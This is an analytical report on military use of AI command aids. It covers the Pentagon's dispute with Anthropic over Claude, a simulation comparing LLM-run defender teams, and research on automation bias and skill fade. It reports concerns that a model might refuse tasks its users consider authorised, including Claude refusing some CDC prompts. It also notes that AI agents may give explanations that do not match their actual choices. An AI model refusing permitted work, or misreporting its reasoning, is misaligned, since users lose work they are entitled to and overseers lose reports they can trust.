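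American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. It was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). ExecutiveGov, citing Axios, reported that it was still the only one deployed there at the height of the dispute. Sources doubted that xAI's Grok, which had just received an agreement for classified work, could be an equivalent replacement.

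In the negotiations, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon announced the supply chain designation, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's organisations to remove Claude within 180 days, by 1 September.

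Estimates of the time needed to replace Claude varied from minutes to a year and a half:

- Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.
- Senior Pentagon officials expected the replacement to take more than a month, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.
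- Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reports the longest estimate.

These figures are compatible if they cover different parts of the job. Loading another model is quick. Connecting it to existing software takes longer, and the department must also certify the new system for secret information. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, told Air Force Times that certification would take a long time and that replacing the models would be expensive. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a top secret facility clearance, so a supplier without a clearance might need about as long, though one that already had a clearance would need less time.

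A headquarters that switches models can easily forget to retest its staff's saved prompts. A prompt that made Claude list its assumptions might not have the same effect on another model, and only testing would reveal the difference. Testing 50 prompts on 20 old cases each, with ten minutes to check each answer, would take about 167 hours, or four weeks' work for one officer.

The Pentagon soon allowed for delays. A memo described in Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) let units keep using Anthropic's tools after six months if the tools were critical to national security. Sources told Reuters that the military had used Claude to support operations against Iran and was still using it after the ban. The removal was apparently still unfinished in late September, more than three weeks after the 180 days ended. Associated Press' *Federal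 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that a new ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier's restrictions give it a say in operations. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

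Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the restrictions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the military move to another supplier.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the Claude models it had delivered to the department. Despite fears of a sudden shutdown, the company could not switch off a deployed model, change it or see the military's prompts. Its restrictions on military use were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. In this respect Claude was much safer to depend on than Starlink, which SpaceX could cut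 off or slow down within hours.

But a delivered copy doesn't improve. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement for Claude rather than update it the way companies update ordinary software, and the department and its cloud providers then test the replacement before anyone uses it. An army that falls out with its supplier can therefore keep a working model, if the contract and its own government allow it, but the copy will gradually fall behind the models that other armies use.

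New versions also make the Pentagon's concern more convincing. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not think Anthropic would need bad intentions to do this. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a small problem of this kind in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency got this fixed because Anthropic cooperated, working with it and other companies.

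Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, makes a more general version of the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and also keep a private veto over lawful operations. But a supplier may know better than its customer what a model cannot do reliably. If Anthropic was right about Claude's limits, dropping the restriction would have removed a warning without making the model more reliable. The Pentagon could still have tested Claude and reached its own view, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed its right to choose another supplier.

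The legal position remained unsettled in November. Judge Lin had ruled one designation unlawful, partly because the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she blocked it permanently. The appeals court upheld a separate designation made under a different law, so the Pentagon could still remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. That ruling did not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products.

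On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

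### Keeping a second model ready

The Pentagon's agreements in May with OpenAI, Google and other companies should make a similar dispute less disruptive. But a backup supplier, like a spare communications route, helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the main one. A law restricting military use of AI could affect every American supplier at once, and several suppliers might insist on the same limit.

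A second contract saves time only if the second model is ready for use. The department would have to certify it for the same networks, connect it to the same data and test it on the staff's prompts. Staff would also need practice with it, which a headquarters could provide by switching models for one day a month. The switch would also show which tasks work only with the usual model. This takes time even when nothing has gone wrong, and a force that expects its supplier to be stable will be tempted to skip it.

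Staff can also compare the answers of two models. Suppose two reports put the enemy on different sides of a river, and each model picks one report arbitrarily. If their choices are independent, the two models will disagree half the time, which alerts the staff to the conflict. With three models, at least one will disagree 75 per cent of the time. But models that learned from similar text may share a bias, such as favouring the more detailed report, which would make them agree more often without making them more accurate. In WARBENCH, conflicting reports sharply lowered the scores of all nine models. If both suppliers' models run in distant data centres, one jammed satellite link can cut off both.

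## Whether command aids centralise or distribute decisions

An army's choice of which headquarters gets a command aid affects who makes decisions. Suppose each of a division's 27 companies sends it 40 reports a day. At two minutes a report, reading all 1,080 takes 36 hours of staff time, so division has to leave most matters to the companies. If an aid condenses each company's reports into a paragraph that takes a minute to read, one officer at division can read them all in 27 minutes. The division commander can then start directing companies that division used to leave alone. But the aid could also send the same summaries to every company commander, who would then know what neighbouring companies were doing without having to ask.

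In the span-of-control model, the same aid can either shorten the time a superior spends on each question or let subordinates settle more questions themselves.

### The centre and the edge

The argument for centralising decisions is strongest for weapons that can reach across a whole theatre of war. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, says in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* that missiles and cyber attacks launched from thousands of miles apart can converge on one target, but somebody has to coordinate them "at a higher level". Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, accepts that there is "a perfectly coherent argument" for an all-powerful theatre commander supported by AI. Computing needs also favour centralisation, since models that run on laptops scored far below those in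 data centres in the WARBENCH tests.

Both men nevertheless think a force built this way would be fragile. Kott says that a command post of a hundred people in tents survives for minutes at the front in Ukraine. A headquarters deep underground is harder to destroy, but it must still exchange messages with hundreds or thousands of aircraft, ships and ground units that an enemy can jam or hit. Kaushal therefore expects initiative to move downwards. He suggests that forward command posts could use AI to plan complex operations without a large staff, so they could coordinate as well as a big headquarters without becoming a big, slow target.

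Kaushal's suggestion depends on the forward post having a good enough edge model and still receiving reports from other units. The post's superiors must also be willing to let it act on its plans, which was the weak point of *Power to the Edge* too. Kott expects armies to go on mixing the two approaches. That seems right, because the same army may have a missile shared by three brigades and a drone flown by two soldiers, which pose different problems.

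### Smaller staffs

An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to make headquarters smaller as well as faster. Each staff section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated judgement of its part of the situation, and must reconcile it with the other sections' estimates. The article argues that software can now do much of the collecting, comparing and updating. It proposes cutting the staff who produce information and keeping most of those who coordinate it and answer for the result. Experienced officers would then spend their time questioning the machine's analysis instead of building their own.

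Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly U.S. Army researchers, also expect smaller staffs. They think software might prepare orders and plans with little human oversight, while people would keep critical decisions and assessments that need judgement. They also think it would be easier to trace who had controlled what if fewer people were involved.

A smaller staff is easier to hide and move, but it has fewer people to cover absences. Suppose a headquarters has eight sections with one expert in each, and each expert has a 10 per cent chance of being dead, ill or out of contact on a given day. All eight will be available only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). With two experts in each section, every section will have at least one available 92 per cent of the time. The article acknowledges this danger and proposes that the Pentagon set up a pilot headquarters to try different designs. No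 results from such a trial have been reported yet, and the article's main evidence that software can take over the work is the Air Force's DASH trials, which tested planning software on carefully prepared data.

Cutting headquarters staff can either centralise or distribute decisions. A division that needs 50 people at headquarters instead of 200 could send its spare planners to the battalions, which could then plan for themselves. It could also abolish the brigade headquarters and direct the battalions from division. The second option saves more money, but it depends on communications links, and an exercise where the links kept working would not expose that weakness.

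### What the Chinese army is asking for

Decision aids can be used to centralise command, especially over autonomous weapons, as Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) note in *China's Military AI Wish List*. They examined more than 9,000 public requests related to AI from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 2023 and 2024. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software to help commanders at the operational level, well above the units doing the fighting, with planning. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a further request, for a system using the Chinese language model DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

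Probasco and colleagues also write that the PLA sees decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officers. This is their interpretation, and they are more cautious in their conclusions, where they write that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in aids for this reason. War on the Rocks attributes the idea to the procurement documents themselves. There is some separate support for this idea. Kaushal told reporters that the PLA's own list of its officers' failings, the "Five Incapables", includes junior officers' inability to operate under uncertainty. An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force argues that Xi Jinping's purges of senior commanders have increased the PLA's reliance on AI.

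Even if the interpretation is correct, we cannot infer from it which level of command will make decisions. A general who distrusts captains can use an aid to make their decisions for them, or give each captain an aid and trust them more. Breaking Defense quotes Kevin Pollpeter, a researcher at the American research organisation CNA, as saying that Chinese writings on information technology favour pushing authority down to the lowest levels, though he doubts this will happen. According to the Australian article, Chinese military publications consistently say that human commanders must make the final decisions, but not which commanders. An older study by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Probasco and her co-authors work, suggested that the PLA might put AI on individual vehicles and weapons because its networks were vulnerable.

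The requests are also limited evidence. Many were small and allowed only three to six months for the work, which suggests they were for experiments. They do not show which systems the PLA adopted or what rules it set for using them. A contract for planning software would also look much the same whether the buyer meant to use it in one headquarters or in fifty.

### How decision rights move to software

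Part of a commander's decision can pass to a command aid's settings rather than to a superior or subordinate. Suppose an aid generates ten courses of action for dealing with armoured vehicles at a bridge and shows the battalion commander three. One of its settings removes any plan likely to lose more than two friendly vehicles. The commander still chooses a plan and signs the order, but the setting has already fixed how much risk is acceptable. The commander may never learn that a plan with higher expected losses would have held the bridge.

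Software that chooses its own sources can have the same effect at an earlier stage. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined aid that maintains the map for a group of warships. The aid queries whichever radars, aircraft, submarines or allies it predicts will best fill the gaps. If it keeps querying radar aircraft and neglects the submarine's sonar, the map will show surface ships well and submarines badly. Richard and colleagues argue that choosing the sources confers decision rights, because it determines what information the commander can reason with. They add that these rights often move without anyone in the organisation deciding to move them.

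Kott suggests that AI could also decide which traffic, such as video, to drop from a jammed network. But a company whose only evidence of refugees on a road is a video would then lose its chance to warn the artillery. The person who sets the AI's priorities may be an engineer who has never met the brigade commander.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, goes further and argues that armies cannot justifiably use software agents based on language models to combine battlefield data or manage battles when lives are at stake, even if a human signs off at the end. If a commander tells such an agent to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, the agent can choose the sensors, reconcile conflicting readings, and judge when it has enough evidence or should consult a person. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because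 a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the charge.

Human staffs also select evidence, which weakens this comparison. No general reads every patrol report, and an intelligence officer who leaves one out can cause the same mistake. If selection alone made the general's judgement worthless, large armies would have lacked human judgement long before they had computers. However, the general knows who the intelligence officer is, has given that officer the job, and can ask what the officer left out. An AI agent may give an explanation that does not match how it made its choice, and it can make far more choices in an hour than anyone could review.

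An army could fix some of this by listing sources that an aid must always consult, having it keep a record of the reports and options it discarded, and naming the person who may change its settings. Davidovic recommends putting some rules in ordinary software that a language model cannot reinterpret. These measures would make the most important choices deliberate, though a commander still could not review every one. Neither paper measured how often decision rights move in this way. Richard and colleagues say they inferred most of the problems from how agents work, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with the systems she describes.

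These shifts also make it harder to tell whether an aid has distributed decisions. If fifty battalions have their own aids but all the aids use the same setting for acceptable losses, the person who chose that setting has made part of every battalion's decision, even though the battalions may appear to be deciding for themselves.

### A commander, an auction and independent defenders

In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, published in October, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) compared central and distributed decisions in a computer simulation. Four defenders guarded a small region against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. Each defender could see only part of the surrounding area and could chase an intruder, hold one of four stations around the region, or go scouting. Catching an intruder also put the defender out of action, so sending two defenders after the same intruder was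 wasteful.

The agents on both sides consulted a language model once for every second of the game, and ordinary software did the flying. The main runs all used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model. Ullah and colleagues organised the defenders in three ways:

- In the commander team, one defender's model gave every defender its task.
- In the auction team, each defender scored its possible tasks with a formula, and its model could adjust the scores within narrow limits. The defenders then exchanged these scores as bids by radio, and each task went to the highest bidder.
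- In the independent team, the defenders used the same formula and models, but each took the task it had scored highest, without an auction.

Suppose defender A scores the first intruder at 1.6, while defender B scores it at 1.4 and the second intruder at 1.3. Without an auction, both chase the first intruder, but in the auction A wins the first and B goes after the second.

Each team played from 30 starting positions, against either two or four intruders, on five kinds of network, for 900 games in all. One network was perfect. Two lost about 30 per cent of messages, one at random and the other in bursts. In the fourth, one defender sent false reports of an intruder's position. In the fifth, radios reached only 15 units in an arena 100 units wide, so messages often had to pass through other defenders.

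In games without false reports, intruders got through in 32 per cent of the commander team's games, 29 per cent of the independent team's and 15 per cent of the auction team's. The gap between the commander and auction teams was 17 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 24, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gap came from games with four intruders. The difference between the commander and independent teams was too small to distinguish from chance.

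The table shows how many points each fault added to a team's rate on the perfect network, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets.

| Network fault | Commander team | Auction team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random message loss | 2 or less either way | 2 or less either way | 2 or less either way |
| Messages lost in bursts | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
| False reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
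| Short radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

The commander team had the largest increase under each of the last three faults, but only the interval for short radio range excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. That result is also the easiest to explain. With short-range radios, only 61 per cent of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived, whereas a defender in the auction team that lost contact could still act on its own scores. The auction worked less well on this network, with two or more defenders committed to the same task in 27 per cent of checks, but the auction team let through no more intruders than before.

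Communications explain only part of the commander team's poor record. Even on the perfect network, intruders got through in 25 per cent of its games, compared with about 15 per cent of the auction team's, a figure inferred from the published results. The main difference seems to be scouting. Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks that the commander's model assigned were for scouting, and it otherwise tended to keep defenders at their stations until an intruder appeared. Intruders were out of every defender's sight for 59 per cent of the time against the commander team and 41 per cent against the auction team. Once the commander team knew about an intruder, it had a defender chasing it nearly as often as the auction team did.

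The auction team scouted more because the researchers had written a formula that rewarded scouting. To test the formula's effect, the researchers let the auction team's models set its weights. Intruders then got through in 53 per cent of games, up from 15 per cent and well above the commander team's 32 per cent. The researchers added this comparison after seeing earlier results, but the increase is too large to dismiss. The auction team therefore did well partly because its low-cost models had little to decide. The closest military equivalent is an air defence battery under "weapons tight", where headquarters sets the rule in advance and the battery applies it.

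With a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in command, intruders got through in 8 of 60 games on the perfect network and 4 of 60 with false reports, compared with 15 and 22 for the low-cost model. The improvement with false reports is clear, but the one on the perfect network could be chance. The stronger model also did much better than the low-cost one when it could set the weights for the auction team. A better model cannot help defenders that never receive its orders, and Ullah and colleagues did not test the stronger model with short-range radios, the fault that did most harm.

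Distributing decisions among copies of the same model gave no protection against a mistake that every copy made. In a smaller trial with five starting positions, the defenders' models also received pictures of each object in the air. When the researchers replaced the intruders' pictures with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds, the stronger model told defenders to ignore them in 61 per cent of its decisions as commander. When each defender had its own copy and full control over its scores, the copies ignored them in 59 per cent of answers. Together the two teams destroyed 34 of 40 intruders without the disguise and 6 of 40 with it. A one-sentence warning that intruders might look like birds cut the rate of ignoring them to 25 per cent for the commander and zero for the separate copies.

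### How far the experiment applies to armies

The experiment differed greatly from a real headquarters. There was no human commander, the arena was flat, and the sensors never made mistakes. Every defender knew exactly where its teammates were, even when it had lost contact with them. The defender sending false reports was never the commander. About half of the four-intruder games in which no intruder got through ended with at least one still alive, so longer games could have changed the rates.

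The simulation also paused while the models generated their answers. A typical answer took 2.0 seconds from the low-cost model and 5.7 seconds from the stronger one. If the clock had kept running, a commander using the stronger model would have made about seven decisions in a 40-second game instead of 40. The delay would have affected all three teams, but the experiment can't show which it would have affected most. Such delays matter less for a brigade planning tomorrow's attack than for four drones trying to stop an intruder.

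Other studies, as Ullah and colleagues summarise them, favour more central control. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of coordinating robots that used language models. Robots that debated until they agreed had the lowest success rate, below that of robots with a central planner. Mixed arrangements did best, and the central planner scaled worst as the number of robots grew. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of agents and arrangements, and found that agents working alone amplified errors more than centrally coordinated ones. In a further study of agents working together on text, a hierarchy was the most resilient to faulty members.

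Differences between the experiments partly explain these conflicting results. Chen's robots had no opponent, and each knew its whole environment, so relying on a central planner had fewer drawbacks. They also reached agreement through dialogue, whereas the auction settled conflicts by a fixed rule. In the perimeter game, defenders that acted alone did no better than those under a commander. For an army, this suggests giving local units clear rules for deciding who does what before giving them more freedom. A headquarters could write those rules in advance, which would make the arrangement partly central, like the mixed arrangements that worked best for Chen and colleagues' robots.

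### What to measure in a real headquarters

Richard and colleagues list eight criteria for judging command and control. They include the quality of information and decisions, whether decisions come in time, how well units coordinate, and whether people's reliance on a system matches its performance. Exercises could measure all eight, but none directly covers who made each decision, so an army would also have to log who decided.

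A useful trial would test the same brigade with the command aid at brigade headquarters only, in the companies only, at both levels, and at neither. Observers would record which level made each decision, how long it took, whether the unit had asked permission, and how often brigade overruled a company. Cutting the link between brigade and the companies without warning would show whether companies with their own aids waited less for permission. The brigade would need to practise with each arrangement first, or the results would mostly reflect unfamiliarity.

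Wins and losses would be too crude a measure. If the true failure rates under two arrangements were 32 and 15 per cent, as in the perimeter game, the standard formula shows that the army would need about 94 exercises with each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No army can afford that many brigade exercises. Recording individual decisions gives far more data from each exercise, although decisions within the same exercise affect one another and so provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

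Companies with their own aids may also interpret the same order differently. Madison and colleagues describe the confirmation briefings that Army units already hold, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. Observers could check whether these restatements differ more among companies with aids than among those without. If they did, the aids would be distributing decisions but weakening coordination.

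Finding decision rights that have moved to software requires a different test. The organisers could give two similar groups of staff the same battle and the same aid. For one group, they would change the aid's default sources or its rule for dropping options, without telling either group. If the groups consistently chose different plans, whoever controlled that setting would be making part of the commander's decision.

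## How staffs come to rely on a command aid

Staff can also hand decisions to an aid through their own habits, without anyone changing its settings. Suppose the aid at battalion headquarters proposes shelling the armoured vehicles at the bridge, based on a three-hour-old drone report. The duty officer, who has seen forty good plans from the aid that month, skims this one and passes it to the commander. The first page gives the time of the report, so the officer could have seen that it was old by checking the clock. Accepting the plan without checking it is an example of automation bias.

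A year later, jamming cuts the link to the aid, and the commander asks for a plan by hand. The same officer has not worked out an artillery mission or a march table since the aid arrived, and needs two hours for a job that once took 30 minutes. The skill has faded through lack of use, even though the officer has not accepted a wrong output this time and the aid may have been right all year.

Automation bias can affect an expert on the first day with a new aid, while skill loss takes longer and can happen even if the aid is perfect. Each makes the other worse. For example, an officer who no longer calculates march times is unlikely to notice that a plan ignores the length of the column.

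### How a wrong plan gets past the staff

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, such as a plan that sends a company through a minefield. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, for example when its summary left out the minefield. Omissions are probably the greater danger with an aid that summarises reports, because the staff have no wrong statement to notice and challenge.

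Staffs usually come to rely on a command aid for sensible reasons. At first they check every plan and find few mistakes. Checking starts to look like wasted time, so they check less and find even fewer mistakes, which seems to confirm that the aid is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when an automated system's accuracy was constant than when it varied.

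A hypothetical example shows how a more reliable aid can do more harm than a less reliable one. Suppose one aid's plans are sound 90 per cent of the time. Its staff check every plan and catch 80 per cent of the bad ones, so 2 bad plans in every 100 reach the commander. A better aid's plans are sound 97 per cent of the time, but its staff have relaxed and check only one plan in five. They therefore catch only 16 per cent of the bad ones, and about 2.5 in every 100 plans reach the commander with faults undetected. Jamming then deprives both aids of reports, and only 70 per cent of their plans are sound. If neither staff changes its habits, the first commander receives 6 bad plans in every 100 and the second receives about 25.

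Time pressure makes careful checking harder. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends that people carefully review every machine-generated target at each stage of targeting. If a system produced 1,000 targets a day and each review took ten minutes, a single stage would take 167 hours of work a day, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with three officers would have to review far fewer targets or review them far less carefully. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

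But people can trust a faulty system for years even without time pressure. The British Post Office's accounting software produced false shortfalls, and the authorities wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Accepting the software's figures meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the case as automation bias because people accepted the figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

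Unlike accounting software, a language model produces polished text, which can hide uncertainty. A tired captain's draft plan often has gaps, question marks and crossings-out where the captain was unsure, but a language model's plan can read just as smoothly when important data are missing as when they are complete. CSET warns that such models can state errors confidently and invent justifications for them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024) also raises concerns about products that work as an all-purpose "battle buddy". A user who talks to one system about enemy units, intelligence and plans may come to treat it like a human companion and give it tasks that nobody has tested it on.

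The layout of the screen also affects how much staff rely on an aid. If the aid's plan appears first, with an "approve" button beneath it, the officer has to find a reason to object. If the officer must first enter an estimate of when the column will arrive, they can easily see whether the aid's estimate differs. Staff who have only seen an aid demonstrated on carefully prepared data, like the data in the Air Force's DASH trials, have also had little chance to learn what its mistakes look like.

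### How planning skill fades

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of skill loss. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches it. She argued that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually monitoring the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

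Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Physical skills like this deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. The operator also takes over when the process is already going wrong and needs more skill than usual.

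Watching the machine does little to maintain these skills. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Staff in a headquarters could likewise tick a box marked "I have checked this plan" without taking in what the plan says.

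Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. Armies lose this experience faster because they often move people between jobs. Suppose a third of a headquarters' planners leave each year, and their replacements have only ever planned with the aid. After three years, 70 per cent of the planners will never have done the job without it. Because none of them has lost a skill, testing individual officers over time would not reveal a decline.

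Even a skilled planner is slow to take over from a command aid in the middle of an operation. Operators who ran industrial plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Planners gain the same kind of understanding by building a plan themselves, such as which bridge they rejected and why, and what they expect the enemy to do next. Planners who approved the aid's version have to work this out once the aid is unavailable.

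Bainbridge's paper is mostly an argument, supported by a few studies of industrial operators, and it applies to military planning by analogy. The experience of airline pilots also applies by analogy. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that automation has made flying much safer but has also given pilots fewer chances to take control in difficult conditions, which may weaken their ability to do it.

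Evidence from medicine suggests that people may perform worse without an AI aid once they are used to having one. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have become less attentive without becoming less able. Spotting a growth is a quick visual task that doctors repeat many times a day, so military planners might lose their skills at a very different rate.

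### Experiments on machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, would take advice from a machine. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

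People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that they learn its limits as they find out more.

The curve is a weaker result than it sounds because it counts good and bad changes alike, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The researchers also did not assign people their background in AI, so other differences between people could explain the result. A separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice helps a little. About half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

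Skill at the task also affected how much people relied on the machine. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. It is reasonable to defer more when you know less, but this result suggests that planners who have lost their skills, and know it, will defer to the aid more often and so get even less practice.

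In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had been to university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
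| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5 per cent | 11.7 per cent |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6 per cent | 11.4 per cent |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The gap remains after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI (second row). The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain it, but acknowledge they cannot prove this. The academy selects its students, and the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The cadets were also volunteers, who received a little course credit.

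The high figures for rejecting good advice are probably misleading. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44 per cent of those rounds, would produce about 519 advised rounds without any such selection, and the researchers counted 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment may still show some reluctance to take good advice, but the 44 per cent rejection rate is not a reliable measure of it.

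The last two rows show that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, since officers should rely more on a well-tested system. However, the advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others in the experiment. A supplier that exaggerates a system's test record can also mislead cadets who pay attention to it.

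In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. That makes the advice easier to resist, so bias may well be stronger in a headquarters where the aid's plan comes first. Neither experiment used a language model or a staff working together, and identifying an aircraft in ten seconds is a very different task from judging a plan. Much of the evidence on officers who use language models is still anecdotal. The Army War College player defended an unworkable plan because the machine had approved it, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

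### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had wrongly identified both aircraft as enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

Patriot has two main modes for responding to a threat it has detected. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set conditions unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, and a person gives the order to fire. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, because a crew has very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita add that training relied on "rote drills" and that Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, though, the system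 was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator approved firing at a target the computer had misidentified.

According to Breaking Defense, the Army responded to the loss of the Tornado with new measures to put people firmly in control, but a Patriot battery still shot down the F/A-18 afterwards. Requiring a person's approval was therefore not enough. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that an Army Research Laboratory team began reviewing the shootings in 2004, after the head of the air defence branch had complained of "unwarranted trust in automation" among crews.

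With so many friendly aircraft flying, any mistake was more likely to be fatal. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. At a hypothetical error rate of one sortie in 1,000 mistaken for a missile, a Patriot system that recognised every missile would have raised 9 real alarms and 41 false ones. Friendly aircraft would have caused 82 per cent of its alarms. Real batteries detected only some of those flights, but a crew could still correctly believe that the computer was right about 99.9 per cent of aircraft and be wrong to trust most of its alarms.

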